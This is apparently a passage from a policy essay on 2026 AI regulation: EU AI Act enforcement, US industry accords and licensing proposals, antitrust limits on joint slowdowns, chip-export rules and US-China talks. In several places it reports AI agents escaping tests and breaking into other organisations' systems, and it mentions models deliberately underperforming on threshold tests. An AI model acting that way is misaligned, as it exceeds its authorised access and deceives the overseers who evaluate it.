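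The European Commission later asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover some of the most alarming failures of 2026, because they involved unreleased models.

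The EU has also postponed some of its rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act's stricter duties will apply to software for recruitment or credit checks only from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. A job applicant whose CV is marked down by a biased program may therefore have to wait some time for this protection.

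The nudify ban could also matter for ordinary image generators. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if it fails to adequately prevent them when users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes. A company would find it hard to defend itself by pointing only to its terms of use. Refusal training and output filters count as possible safeguards, so the ban gives companies a reason to adopt the results of safety research.

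In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent board committee is to meet to review compliance. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. These steps are sensible, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

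Congress had passed nothing comparable by then. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight there were no new laws and no real enforcement. His second essay, in November, was more specific. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban a release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

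OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards before moving to each new level of capability, but did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in November's midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

Amodei's proposals resemble approval regulation, in which a company needs a regulator's permission before it sells a product and sometimes before it develops one. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for AI, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning a very large training run would first have to describe the model, predict its abilities and show that its security was good enough. The regulator would monitor the training and set tests that the model had to pass before release.

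American drug regulation has a similar history. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. *Certified Safe* also reports that American commercial aviation, with over ten million flights a year, had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication.

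However, aircraft inspectors know much better what to test than AI regulators do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators still lack a complete list of what makes a model safe, or reliable experiments to prove it. Approval would therefore depend on safety research for its tests, while the research depends on law to get reckless companies to use them. A company could also secretly use an unapproved model internally.

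### The price of being cautious alone

An invented example shows how law can help a cautious company. Two companies each sell £50 million of AI services. A safety test costs £5 million and delays a product's release. If only one company runs the test, it also loses £20 million of sales to its rival because of the delay. The table shows how much the company in the left-hand column has left, in millions of pounds, after paying for any test.

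| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 45 | 25 |
| Company skips the test | 70 | 50 |

A company gains £25 million by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. If a law sets an expected penalty above that, both companies will run the test, and each will have £45 million left. The test costs £5 million with or without the law. The other £20 million is what a company would lose by being the only one to test, and the law removes that loss.

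This can work with self-interested companies, but each must believe that the regulator will also catch its rival if the rival skips the test. If a company thinks its rival will get away with it, it still expects to lose £20 million in sales by running the test, and has more reason to risk skipping it too.

### Can laboratories make their own agreement?

Companies could try to agree on a common standard without waiting for a law, but they would then have to worry about competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several things laboratories might do together: test each other's models, tell each other about accidents, share computing power for safety work, or agree to stop development if a model crossed a danger threshold.

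Different kinds of cooperation between developers carry different legal risks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and it is hard to see how that would harm customers. A joint pause looks more like a cartel, because rivals would be agreeing to supply less. Sharing information could create legal problems if it included prices or release plans.

Felstead argues that fear of an investigation may prevent useful cooperation even where the law would allow it. The American competition authorities published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for guidance specific to AI safety.

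In September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The companies' legal worries were reasonable, since customers soon sued over the alleged coordination.

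Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The example of the two companies gives their suspicion some support. Each company has £45 million if both test but £50 million if neither does, so broad permission to coordinate would also let them agree to drop the test. An exemption for sharing accident reports and testing methods would carry less of this risk than one for deciding together how fast to go.

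Competition law is probably a small obstacle to joint testing and a larger one to a joint pause. A pause required by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

### Keeping the means from malicious developers

If the authorities cannot find a malicious developer, they may still be able to find the companies he depends on. On the first day of the nudify ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The companies that run these services have offices in Europe and a great deal to lose. A nudify site removed from search results and app stores loses customers, even if nobody learns who runs it.

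Governments can apply the same idea to the chips that train AI models. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the computing power of such chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent people from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

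Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers data centres that share work between them, and customers who rent through an intermediary. A data centre that already has the chips may need permission before serving such a customer.

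The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions used earlier for training costs, 750 chips would take over 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but only seven or eight months to repeat Kimi K2.5's. Adapting an existing model would take far fewer chips. The rule can therefore slow a company training one of the world's largest models, but it will hardly affect a gang removing the refusals from a free one.

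Chip controls also restrict customers by nationality rather than by intention. A Chinese company that makes a customer-service chatbot may need a licence for its computing power, while a fraudster in London can still rent chips. Premise 4 of the sceptic's argument covers both hostile governments and small groups, but chip controls are aimed almost entirely at hostile governments.

The customer check may be the rule's most useful feature for other purposes. Suppliers must find out who owns the companies that a data centre serves. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, so suppliers gain no advantage by not asking. Banks already must run similar checks on their customers, and a government could extend such checks to anyone who rents a very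 large number of chips.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service. The Bureau had also supported a bill to widen its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

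Model weights are harder to control than chips. A customs officer can count chips, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a hard drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. Companies have good commercial reasons to guard their weights, but less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, which would probably use the model in ways that did the company little harm. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator check security before training starts, when there are no weights to steal.

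A regulator with the power to approve releases could also let a company sell access to a model run on its own computers but forbid it to publish the weights. That would keep a new ability from malicious developers until somebody else published an equally good model. The companies most likely to do so are Chinese and outside the reach of an American or European regulator.

Criminal law adds the threat of prison for people who have no money to lose. It can also let the police act before an attack, if preparing one is a crime. But fraud and hacking are already illegal almost everywhere, and people who do this from countries where they are safe from arrest have carried on. A new offence of using AI for fraud would not make them any easier to arrest.

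### What the objections leave standing

The objection that rules only bind the law-abiding is true of safeguards that an anonymous fraudster would have to apply himself. It is much weaker against rules for reckless companies, which have addresses, bank accounts and shareholders. The companies whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026 did not hide from regulators. The objection also overlooks suppliers such as app stores, which can obey a law even when a developer won't.

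Critics also say that strict rules will drive AI development abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. To escape them, a company would have to give up its European customers, which few large companies would want to do. Small operators can move more easily. By April 2026, almost no nudify site had introduced the age checks required by British law, which suggests that many small operators will ignore laws made in other countries.

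Export controls do not stop all chips from being diverted. The American rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The United States has threatened import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion. Congress is also considering closer tracking of chips sold abroad, which would hardly be necessary if the existing controls always worked.

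The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese companies ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed some sales. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders despite the controls, but nobody knows how good they would have been with unlimited American chips.

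The worry about concentrated power is more serious. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In the example above, the £5 million test costs each company a tenth of its sales, but it would cost a company with a tenth as many customers all of its sales.

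Proposed rules usually exempt small developers. Amodei proposes rules only for companies at or near the frontier, but he does not define the frontier. Existing laws rely partly on the amount of computing used in training. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 is especially risky. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below both limits, while the much weaker GPT-4 was above the EU's. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit will exempt increasingly capable models. A limit based on test results would match the danger more closely, but a company might have an incentive to make its model do badly on the test.

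The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and distrusts the industry. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but the rules may outlast the public's attention. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, and one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it. One disputed point was whether federal rules would override stricter state laws. Amodei now says they should not.

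Open research would suffer somewhat. Most academic work would fall well below any threshold, like the $30,000 models on which O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering. Researchers who study the most capable open-weight models would lose more if companies could no longer publish the weights. Supervised access to a company's computers could make up for part of this loss, but the company would then decide who may study its product. Exemptions also can't resolve the conflict over small models. Sacks wants to protect the many custom ones that businesses use, while safety advocates worry about small models because anyone can download and alter them.

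### Talks between the United States and China

National rules don't bind developers in other countries, so only those countries' governments can restrain them, and China's is the most important. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

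Later that month both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government uses "AI". The difference seems harmless as long as officials know they are discussing the same thing, but a treaty restricting "superintelligence" would need a better definition.

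Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

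The rule on renting chips came out days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures. This is another example of the security dilemma, and it gives Chinese officials less reason to accept limits that Washington proposes.

A joint slowdown looks unlikely for now. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Chinese experts who met in Hong Kong after the November essays rejected the American companies' call to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, put development first but accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. Another expert, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. American advocates of regulation want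 much the same, so the two countries may find it easier to agree on safety standards than on a slowdown.

The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November. Nothing they had agreed by then limited any developer in either country. The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had noticed and reported the escape and the officials believed the explanation.
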